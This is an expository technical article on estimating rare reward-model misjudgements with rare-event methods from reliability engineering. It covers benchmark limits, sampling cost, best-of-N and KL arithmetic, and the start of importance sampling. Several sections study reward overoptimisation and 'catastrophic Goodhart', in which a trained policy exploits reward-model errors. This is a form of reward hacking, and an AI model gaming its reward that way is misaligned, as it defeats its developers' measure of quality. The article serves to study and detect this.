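# Estimating the rare errors of reward models: rare-event methods from reliability engineering

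## What a reward model's rare errors are and why counting cannot measure them

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which developers use in place of a human opinion of how good the response is. They need this substitute because training a large language model produces far more responses than people could read. Some of a reward model's mistakes are common enough to show up in a test set of a few thousand examples. Others occur on one input in a hundred thousand, or one in a billion, and a test set of that size will almost certainly contain none of them.

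Engineers who design bridges and aircraft have a similar problem, since they need to know how often a structure will fail when failures are very rare. Reliability engineering, the field that studies such failures, has developed several ways to estimate very small probabilities, and *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) surveys the main ones. Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to language models. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of a reward model's error rate that uses them, so most conclusions about reward models are inferred from related work.

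### How developers train and use reward models

The training data consist of preference pairs. For one prompt x there are two responses, and a person or an automatic procedure marks the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard formulation, which goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that y₁ wins a comparison with y₂ is

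P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)).

Dividing top and bottom by the first term shows that this depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))).

This loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected response scores higher.

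Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the formula's result, so a raw score of 7 has no fixed meaning. Because the loss is an average, training barely penalises very rare mistakes. If the model scores one pair in a million in the wrong order, with a gap of 10, that pair adds only about 0.00001 to the average loss.

Some newer reward models are generative language models that produce a verdict as text, sometimes after written reasoning. Many researchers prompt a general-purpose language model to act as the judge. Here, "reward model" covers all of these.

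Developers use reward model scores mainly to select answers and to train language models. In best-of-N selection, a language model generates N answers to a prompt and the system returns the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use reward models to filter training data. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that mathematics and code often allow an automatic check that makes a learned reward unnecessary, but general conversation, advice and writing have no such check.

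### What current benchmarks measure

The usual measure of a reward model is its ranking accuracy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines this accuracy over a finite set of preference pairs that the model did not see in training. It is the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, with each tie counted as half.

RewardBench 2 is a harder version of this test. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real users and previously unreleased. Most come with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing yields 25%. The prompts cover six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties" (questions with several right answers). The best model that Malik and colleagues list, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, with results ranging from 98.4% on staying on topic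 to 66.3% on precise instruction following.

Scores have since risen slowly. In May 2026, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reported 85.1% for a system that combines a rubric, an overall grade and small programs that check explicit constraints. In June, *Skill-RM* (2026) reported 85.0%, or 86.0% when the judge also had reference material for each example. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), from November, has the newest figures. A fast decision model called d1-ultra scored 87.5% on the 1,763 items outside the ties domain, while on a sample of 300 items Claude Opus with thinking scored 88.5% and GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 82.7%. The one-point gap between d1-ultra and Opus is within sampling error for samples of that size.

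Judges score lower when the better answer looks worse. On the "hard" level of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the rejected answer is more elaborate than the correct one, the four fast judges that *To Jev or Not to Jev* ran on the full set scored between 73.1% and 82.1%. Long documents are difficult too, at least for conventional reward models. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 picked the better of two long research reports in 91.9% of cases, while the best reward model with a plain numerical output did so in 68.1%. On computer-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, the top judge in *OSReward* (2026), reached 89.7%, just short of the roughly 90% that the paper calls a common working bar for a training reward.

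Most of these error rates are above 10%. They measure ordinary mistakes and give almost no information about an error that occurs once in a million inputs. The expected number of such errors among 1,763 items is 0.0018, so a reward model with that flaw and one without it would get the same score.

A larger benchmark of the same kind would not solve this, because its builders select the items. Malik and colleagues cut about 3,000 candidate prompts to 1,865 and set one good response against three bad ones. This is a sensible way to separate strong models, but it produces a mix of inputs that occurs nowhere in use. Liu and colleagues discarded sets of reports whose reference scores differed by more than 10 or 30 points out of 100, depending on the source, because those comparisons were too easy. A reward model that on rare occasions ranks a terrible report above an excellent one would make that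 mistake on the pairs that such a filter removes.

Accuracy also gives every wrong ranking the same weight. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticizes this because some wrong rankings are harmless to the policy during training, or even help it. The paper also reports that accuracy often correlates poorly with the language model's quality after RLHF. Its own measures, which weight errors by the harm they do, usually correlate better, though sometimes still weakly.

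### Three definitions of a misjudgement

To estimate how often a reward model fails, an investigator first has to define failure. This requires a reference judge to decide whether the reward model was wrong. The judge can be a group of people, a stronger model or an automatic check. Judges also make errors, but the definitions can treat the judge's verdict as the truth. Let s(x, y) be the judge's score for response y to prompt x. Failure can then be defined in three ways.

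- **Misranked pair.** The judge rates y₁ above y₂, and r(x, y₁) is less than r(x, y₂). The input is a prompt with two responses.
- **Margin error.** The reward model's score differs from the judge's by more than a stated margin m, so that |r(x, y) − s(x, y)| > m. The input is a prompt with one response.
- **Overrated bad answer.** The judge puts the response below a floor b, so that s(x, y) < b, and the reward model puts it above a high threshold t, so that r(x, y) > t. The input is again a prompt with one response.

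Only the misranked pair is well defined for raw Bradley-Terry scores, because the arbitrary constant cancels when two scores are compared. A margin error requires the reward model's scores and the judge's to be on the same scale. An investigator could fit the reward model's scores to the judge's on a sample of ordinary responses, but the choice of fit then becomes part of the definition of a margin error. The threshold for an overrated answer needs similar care if raw scores drift from one prompt to another.

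The definitions can diverge widely on a hard case. Suppose the prompt asks for a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. A response assumes that the list of such primes is finite, multiplies them all together, multiplies by 4 and adds 1. It claims that because the result leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, it must have a prime factor that does too, and that this factor cannot be on the list. The response is well organised and closely resembles the textbook proof for primes that leave remainder 3, but its argument is wrong. If the list contains only 5, the construction gives 21, whose prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. Because the theorem is true, checking only the conclusion would not reveal the error.

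Put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the reference judge give this proof 0.1 and a correct but terse proof 0.95. Take a margin of 0.5, a floor of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.8. Three imaginary reward models then give these results:

| Reward model | Score of wrong proof | Score of correct proof | Misranked pair? | Margin error on the wrong proof? | Overrated bad answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
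| A | 0.70 | 0.85 | No | Yes | No |
| B | 0.82 | 0.93 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.55 | 0.50 | Yes | No | No |

Reward model C is the only one to misrank the pair, although its score for the wrong proof is the lowest of the three. Reward models A and B would both pass a benchmark made of this pair. The result of a ranking test also depends on which correct proof the wrong one is paired with. If the correct proof had been clumsy and reward model A had scored it 0.60, reward model A would have misranked the pair, even with its score for the wrong proof unchanged at 0.70.

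With these numbers, every overrated bad answer is also a margin error, because a score above 0.8 and a true value below 0.3 differ by more than 0.5. The same is true whenever t − b is at least m. Overrated bad answers are then rarer than margin errors, possibly by orders of magnitude. Neither error is related to misranking in this way.

The right definition of an error depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-N selection depends on how answers are ranked, mostly near the top. A data filter with a cut-off lets through bad answers that are scored too high. In reinforcement learning, the size of the score can matter as well as the ranking. Some evidence suggests that errors at the top of the score range are a distinct phenomenon. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examined the top eighth of scores in 65 test cells across five tasks, and incorrect answers outweighed correct ones in six cells,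 all on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. The top eighth is still a far larger fraction of answers than one in a million.

The margin should also be wide enough to exclude ordinary disagreement among raters. Wang and colleagues found that in one dataset, where several people rated the same responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the ratings spanned at least two points, half the scale, on 43% of the examples. On such examples, a margin error may mean only that the reward model's scores match one group of raters. The wrong proof is a clearer case because 21 equals 3 times 7.

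### The reference distribution

A reward model has no failure probability by itself. It is a fixed function, and for a given definition and judge each input either is a misjudgement or is not. Probability enters only with a rule for how often each input comes up. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, make that rule part of their formal problem, which is to estimate the probability that a model's output has a certain property when the input comes from a specified distribution. For a reward model, this reference distribution covers prompts and responses together. If P(x) is the probability of a prompt and π(y | x) the probability that the policy answers it with y, the failure probability is

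p = Σ P(x) π(y | x) F(x, y),

where the sum runs over all prompts and responses, and F(x, y) is 1 for a misjudgement and 0 otherwise. For misranked pairs the sum takes in a second response. When p is too small for ordinary sampling to measure, it is the tail failure rate.

The wrong proof shows how much the same reward model's failure rate depends on the choice of distribution. Suppose one user prompt in 10,000 asks for a proof of this type, the policy makes this mistake in one answer out of 100, and the reward model overrates it every time. The failure rate is then one in a million over all user traffic, but one in 100 over prompts that ask for such proofs, which any decent test would catch. Over random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), it is practically zero. The overall rate also doesn't show how the failures cluster, because a weakness that affects every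 prompt one time in a million would give the same figure.

There are four kinds of reference distribution an investigator might use, and each has a drawback.

Real user prompts are the natural choice for estimating how often a failure will happen in service, and a company can sample them from its logs. But it cannot calculate the probability of a given prompt, which several of the methods that improve on counting require. Logs also contain a limited number of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates the rates of unwanted behaviour on realistic conversations, loses resolution once the behaviour is rare enough.

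A policy's sampled answers supply the other half of the input. Anyone with access to the policy's next-token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of a whole response. But the policy changes during training, and the distribution of its answers changes with it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing and tested them on fixed pairs of human-written stories. Judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed with a reference model more often than judges that answered at once. When the same judges supplied the training signal for new policies, however, those that answered at once produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. The change in distribution may explain this reversal, but the two groups of judges were also trained differently and the ratings came from a learned reference,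 so there is no single clear cause. Raychev and colleagues are still right to treat agreement on human stories and agreement on a policy's stories as different measurements.

Random token strings are the easiest to handle mathematically. Wu and Hilton used eight distributions that pick each token independently, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words in random order. The probability of any string is known exactly, and sampling takes almost no compute. A reward model's failure rate on these strings would be well defined but of little practical interest, because almost no user types them.

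The remaining option is to construct a distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues' framework, RARETRAP, does this by converting random numbers into prompts with a fixed rule derived from a separate language model. Anyone can reproduce the distribution and test several models on it. However, the prompts differ from what people ask, and changing the language model used to construct them changes the measured failure rate of the same target model. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their probabilities as "controlled reference measures" and warn against reading them as failure rates in deployment. An estimate of a reward model's error rate on a constructed distribution would need the same warning.

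In nearly every use, a language model, called the policy, generates the responses that the reward model scores. The reward model's failure rate on a prompt x is the probability that the policy, sampling as usual, generates a response that the reward model misjudges. This has the same form as the probability that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions or produces a particular word, so methods for estimating the probability of rare language-model outputs also apply to the rare responses that a reward model misjudges.

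This follows from the definitions, but how well a given method works on a reward model has to be tested by experiment, partly because recognising a failure takes more work. Wu and Hilton only had to check which token their model ranked first, whereas recognising a misjudgement requires running the reward model and getting a verdict from the reference judge. Eshra and colleagues note that some work on rare behaviour varies the prompt, while other work fixes the prompt and varies the sampled answer. Both vary at once when a reward model is in use, which also adds randomness.

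### The cost of plain counting

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw n inputs from the reference distribution, have the judge check each one, and divide the number of failures by n. Statisticians call this plain Monte Carlo. Its error is easy to work out. Each input contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent draws has the same mean, so the estimate is right on average, and a variance n times smaller, p(1 − p)/n. The relative error is the standard deviation divided by the true probability:

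relative error = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)).

For small p this is very nearly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on the number of failures. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. If p is one in a million, seeing 100 failures takes about 100 million judged samples.

One strength of the formula, which Beck and Zuev emphasise, is that it does not depend on the number of input dimensions or the shape of the set of failures. It gives the same error whether a response is ten tokens long or ten thousand, and whether the failures form one cluster or are scattered and unrelated. More sophisticated methods give up some of this robustness for speed.

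The price of the robustness is the sample size:

| True failure rate p | Judged samples for a 10% relative error | Samples without a failure that bound p at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 3 billion |

Solving the same formula for the error rate gives the smallest rate that a benchmark of a given size can measure to within 10% of its value. That rate is about 5% for the 1,763 items of RewardBench 2 outside the ties domain and 23% for the 331 comparisons of DeepResearch RewardBench.

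One hundred million samples is 2.5 times the size of the dataset behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which contains 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated, and was collected for a whole family of reward models. If people judged the samples at one minute each, the work would take more than 800 years full-time, and checking a number theory proof properly takes longer than a minute. An automatic judge at one cent per verdict would cost a million dollars for one reward model, one definition of failure and one reference distribution.

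When counting overrated bad answers, the judge can skip every response that scores below the threshold, because none of those can be a failure. If one response in 100 scores above it, the number of verdicts drops from 100 million to one million, but the policy still has to generate all 100 million responses and the reward model has to score them. When counting misranked pairs, responses can be reused, since 1,000 answers to a prompt form almost half a million pairs. However, one badly overrated answer can cause up to 999 of these pairs to be misranked, so the pairs are not independent and the formula for the relative error no longer applies.

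Wu and Hilton ran small language models on 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs for each distribution to get true values against which to compare their methods. They looked at outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. An output with probability one in 100,000 should occur about 43,000 times, which gives a relative error of half a percent. At one in a billion, the expected count is about four and the relative error is near 50%. So even billions of samples, each easy to check without a judge, give only a rough estimate of a one-in-a-billion probability.

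Often the count of failures will be zero, but this still gives an upper bound on the failure rate p. The probability of no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. With no failures in n samples, we can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The Bayesian treatment in Beck and Zuev gives nearly the same bound. With a uniform prior over p, observing no failures in n samples gives a posterior distribution with 95% of its mass below about 3/(n + 1).

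The rule gives an upper bound with far fewer samples than a measurement needs. Three million samples with no failures support the claim that p is below one in a million, whereas measuring p at that level takes 100 million. But if p is exactly one in a million, three million samples will contain at least one failure 95% of the time, and a single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The test is therefore likely to support the claim only if the true rate is well below one in a million. At one in ten million, for instance, three million samples will contain no failures about three times in four.

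A run with no errors also does not distinguish between small probabilities. Wu and Hilton observe that when p is far below 1/n, the sample average is almost always zero, whether p is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They care about the difference because the input distribution can shift, which can make rare inputs much more likely. The difference would not matter if the reward model only ever saw inputs from the reference distribution.

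## How selection and training make a rare error common

In practice the inputs do shift, because developers use reward model scores to change which responses their systems produce. Suppose a policy writes a certain kind of bad answer once in a million responses, and the reward model gives such answers excellent scores. Once developers select or train for high scores, that kind of answer may become common.

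Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning favour high-scoring responses by design, whatever the reason for the score. They make an error more frequent, by an amount that depends on the method, if three conditions hold. First, the reward model must give high scores to some bad answers, the overrated bad answers defined earlier. Whether a particular reward model does so is an empirical question that a rare-event estimate would test. Second, the policy must produce such an answer often enough for the optimisation to come across it. Third, the answer must outscore the good answers it competes with.

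### Best-of-N selection

Let p be the probability that a single response contains the error, and assume responses with the error always score higher than responses without it. Best-of-N then returns a response with the error whenever at least one of the N samples contains it, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 in 10,000 and N is 1,000, this probability is 9.5%, so selection makes the error about 950 times as common.

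Many bad answers score well without reaching the top. In the earlier example of the prime-number proofs, reward model B gave the wrong proof 0.82 and the correct one 0.93, so it would choose the correct proof whenever the samples included one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive a formula that covers this case. Let F be the probability that a random response scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-N returns y with probability F^N − (F⁻)^N. The formula also works for a group of responses that are adjacent in the ranking, and it gives these frequencies for three kinds of error:

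| N | Top-scoring error, p = 1 in a million | Top-scoring error, p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 10,000, but 1 response in 1,000 scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% | 0.003% |

The error in the last column is most frequent at an N of about 950 and then becomes less frequent, because a large sample nearly always contains a response that scores higher. Only errors at the very top of the ranking keep becoming more frequent as N increases.

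Because F^N − (F⁻)^N is never more than N(F − F⁻), best-of-N can multiply the frequency of a response by at most N. So if the tail failure rate is p, meaning that the reward model misjudges a fraction p of the policy's single responses, it misjudges at most a fraction Np of the selected responses. A developer who uses best-of-1,000 can be sure that fewer than one in 1,000 selected responses is misjudged if p is below one in a million.

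### What a rare event costs in KL divergence

Reinforcement learning has no such cap. Developers usually restrain it with a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy P has moved from the starting policy Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)).

The sum runs over all responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical policies have a divergence of zero.

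For best-of-N, the divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. Many papers treated this expression as exact until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. For instance, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as N increases. The bound is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, which is often true of long texts.

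The divergence is an average over the new policy's outputs, so a change that affects few outputs costs little. Suppose training raises the total probability of some set of responses from p to a, and leaves the relative probabilities inside and outside the set alone. The cost is

a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − p)),

and no other way of reaching a is cheaper. Lifting a one-in-a-million event to 1% of outputs costs 0.08 nats by this formula, and lifting it to 50% costs 6.2 nats. Extra rarity adds little, since going from one in a billion to 1% costs only 0.15 nats. By comparison, the bound for best-of-2 is 0.19 nats, and best-of-2 can at most double an error's frequency. A KL limit that looks strict can therefore allow a ten-thousandfold increase in one particular error.

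These are the minimum KL divergences, and training may produce larger ones. The policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty of strength β gives each response a probability proportional to Q(y) exp(r(x, y)/β). If ordinary responses all score about the same and the error scores 9.2β more, the error rises from one in a million to 1% at close to the minimum divergence. If scores are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the error occupies the top millionth, the policy must also make all the other high-scoring responses more likely. Reaching 1% then requires a divergence of 8.2 nats, the same as the bound for best-of-10,000. The danger therefore depends both on how often the error occurs and on how far its score exceeds those of other responses.

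### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of what happens when a policy pursues an imperfect reward. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges, and its "gold" scores counted as the truth. It labelled the training data for smaller proxy reward models, and the experimenters then optimised against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with

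d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty strength above). The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that d, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to N = 1,000 and then checked it up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. In their setup a KL penalty worked like stopping the training early and gave no better gold score at a given divergence. They also warned that a very small, well-aimed change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

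*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, also accounted for the amount of preference data. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward grows as the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-8,192, fit this prediction well, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fits almost equally well. More data raises this limit slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

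Accuracy can fall steeply as N, the number of sampled answers, grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer questions and an open reward model pick the best of up to 512 answers. On GSM8K (school mathematics problems), accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On the BigBench-Hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. When Yu and colleagues lowered the scores of answers unlike the Llama model's typical output, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. This supports their explanation that large N favours unusual answers, on which the reward model is unreliable.

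The wrong answers that took over on GSM8K between the peak and N = 512 made up nearly 8% of the selections. Best-of-512 multiplies an answer's frequency by at most 512, so the policy must originally have produced these wrong answers at least once in about 6,600 responses. Ordinary sampling can measure errors of that frequency when answers are easy to check. The experiment therefore confirms that selection amplifies moderately rare errors, but gives no evidence that the reward model has one-in-a-million errors. The same drop in average score can also result from a slight decline in every answer or from a few terrible ones.

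### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL limit protects against errors in the reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. Their answer depends on the tail of X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0, as in a power law. Other distributions, such as the normal, are light-tailed.

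Their central theorem is that a shift with arbitrarily small KL divergence can make the mean of any heavy-tailed distribution arbitrarily large. The proof moves a little probability far into the tail. Suppose a score above x has probability 1/x³. Scores above 10,000 then have probability 10⁻¹², and raising this to one in 1,000 adds more than 10 to the average score with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 adds at least as much, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If a score above x instead has probability e^(−x), adding 10 to the average requires a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

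Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. If utility is light-tailed and the error makes the reward heavy-tailed, some policies very close to the starting policy achieve arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the starting policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their result establishes only that such policies exist, and whether training finds one depends on how the training proceeds.

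They also prove a reassuring result. If error and utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises expected utility without limit. Independence is a demanding assumption. It fails if, for example, the reward model tends to make its largest errors on mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with variance 1, and X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet nearly all responses with very high reward have utility below 1, because a large error is a far more likely cause of a high reward than a large V. (The paper gives the limit of the expected utility as 0. It is in fact 1, but in either case it doesn't grow.)

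To find out which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, built on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and on the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They collected scores for 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens, and Starling scores for 16,000 shorter texts written by a Llama chat model. Among other methods, they used the Hill estimator, which takes the k largest values in a sample, divides each by the (k + 1)th largest, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail falls as a power x^(−c), the logarithms average 1/c, so the estimate should settle at a steady value as k varies. For the Llama texts it did not settle, and the scores looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

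Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also ran a discrete search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The search found texts with fairly high scores, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write them. The highest-scoring text had a natural log probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and would gain only about 0.026 in average reward, so a KL limit works well against such an error. The divergence is larger than the 0.08 nats computed earlier entirely because the starting probability is e^(−1,340) instead of one in a million.

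This evidence suggests that scores are light-tailed, but the theorems concern errors, which Kwa and colleagues did not measure, as they had no reference judge. They argue that light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely, since heavy tails in X and V would have to cancel out. But a light tail limits the size of extreme errors and does not limit how often they occur. A reward model with scores between 0 and 1 has the lightest possible tail, and can still give a perfect score to one terrible answer in a thousand, or in a billion. The samples were also small for this purpose. By the rule of three, 16,000 texts without an anomaly only show that anomalies are rarer than about 1 in 5,300.

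Kwa and colleagues noticed that their findings did not fit well with the overoptimisation curves, since light-tailed, independent errors should not make the true score fall. They proposed that errors depend on utility, so that responses with large errors also tend to be worse.

### Later work on reward tails

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL limit with a limit on the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. At order 2, this divergence is log Σ P(y)²/Q(y). Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1% then gives a divergence of 4.6 nats, compared with 0.08 under KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a limit keeps the average reward finite even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. They show that best-of-N also keeps it finite for these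 rewards. The reason is that the Rényi divergence of best-of-N is at most log N for every order above 1, a bound given in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

Open reward models again looked roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so Zhang and colleagues made the tails heavy artificially. They raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. Under a KL penalty, the score that a stronger reward model gave the policy rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties it mostly rose and levelled off. The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so the original and altered reward models would have the same ranking accuracy on any benchmark, and best-of-N would choose the same responses with either. The change matters only in training that uses the size of the score, so an estimate based on misranked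 pairs would miss this danger.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use the Hill estimator to decide how aggressively to select among responses to each prompt. Their scores run from 0 to 1, and unlike Kwa and colleagues, they call a tail "heavy" when many responses score close to the maximum. Their method relies less on the reward model for these prompts and selects more aggressively where high scores are rare. In tests with up to 1,024 samples, ordinary best-of-N typically gained accuracy at first and then lost some of it, while the adaptive method largely avoided the loss. The estimated tails varied widely across 500 prompts, so a single estimate for a whole reward model can hide large differences between prompts. Hsu and colleagues caution that the estimator is noisy with fewer than 50 samples. It also measures only scores, and measuring errors would require verdicts from a reference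 judge.

### Low average error does not guarantee low regret

Regret is the true quality lost by using the policy that training produces instead of the best one available. Suppose that before training, a policy writes an answer worth 0 once in a million responses, and the reward model scores it 1. All its other answers are worth 0.8, and the reward model scores them correctly. The mean squared error is one in a million, which would count as excellent on any benchmark. But training without a KL limit leads to a policy that always writes the worthless answer, with a regret of 0.8. The same thing happens if the bad answer starts at any other probability above zero, so no positive level of average error guarantees low regret by itself. This is known as error-regret mismatch.

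A guarantee is possible if the policy can only move so far. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, study reward shift, in which a reward model learns from one policy's responses and then scores another's. They prove that the gap between a policy's average reward and its true average quality is at most

√(mean squared error on the training distribution) × √(Σ P²/Q),

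where P is now the distribution of prompts and responses under the trained policy and Q is the one on which the reward model was trained. If the starting policy supplied the training data in the example, the first factor is 0.001. Raising the bad answer to 1% of outputs makes the second factor about 10, so the bound is 0.01. Raising it to half makes the factor 500 and the bound 0.5. The actual gaps are also 0.01 and 0.5, so for an error this concentrated the bound is almost exact. The sum is the same one that appears in the order-2 Rényi divergence, so a limit on that divergence also limits the damage. Applying the bound to a real system is harder because, as Tang and colleagues point out, preference labels do not reveal the squared error against the true reward.

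### Errors that stay rare

Many misjudgements never become common. If a reward model ranks an excellent answer in the bottom half, best-of-10 will choose an answer from that half less than once in 1,000 times. Training makes underrated answers rarer still. Losing a good answer this way matters when good answers are scarce, but hardly at all when the policy writes plenty of them.

Errors in ranking poor answers are similarly harmless. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a policy whose responses have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. In this setup, when the KL divergence reaches 3.6 nats, 63% of the outputs come from the top 1% of the reward model's ranking and almost none from the bottom half. A reward model that ranks the best tenth correctly and misgrades the rest still gives nearly optimal results at moderate divergence, but if the reward model reverses the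 order at the top, quality collapses as training continues.

Their experiments suggest that current scorers are weak at comparing top responses. They tested rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one, against the preferences of GPT-4.1. The rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40% to 49% of pairs from a stronger model, compared with 66% to 70% of pairs from a weaker one. Ties counted as wrong, so figures below 50% do not mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing. The results suggest that common errors may do more damage than rare ones when a scorer has to choose between good answers.

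Some errors are also too rare for optimisation to find. Best-of-1,000 can raise a one-in-a-trillion error to one in a billion at most. Reinforcement learning can directly reward only responses that the policy has sampled, and a training run with a million samples has about a 0.1% chance of including a one-in-a-billion error if the error's probability stays fixed. But training may change that probability. Rewarding long, confident proofs, for instance, could make a particular kind of wrong proof far more likely before the policy has ever written one. An estimate of the error rate under the starting policy would then be too low for the later policy.

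## Importance sampling and what sets its variance

Plain counting is slow because nearly every sample is an input the reward model judges correctly. Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the change. The *Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* gives the example of a telephone network that very rarely rejects a call. Simulating normal traffic until enough rejections occur would take a long time, so the engineer changes the simulation's settings to make rejections frequent, then uses the results to calculate the rejection rate under normal traffic.

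### The estimator

Let z be one input to the reward model, meaning a prompt with its response or responses. The failure rate is again p = Σ P(z) F(z), where P is the reference distribution and F is 1 for a misjudgement. Now take any other distribution Q, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(z) gives

p = Σ Q(z) × [P(z)/Q(z)] × F(z),

which is an average over inputs drawn from Q. The ratio w(z) = P(z)/Q(z) is the importance weight. The investigator draws n inputs from Q, has the judge check them, adds up the weights of the misjudged ones and divides by n. A misjudgement that is 1,000 times as common under Q as under P counts as a thousandth of a failure.

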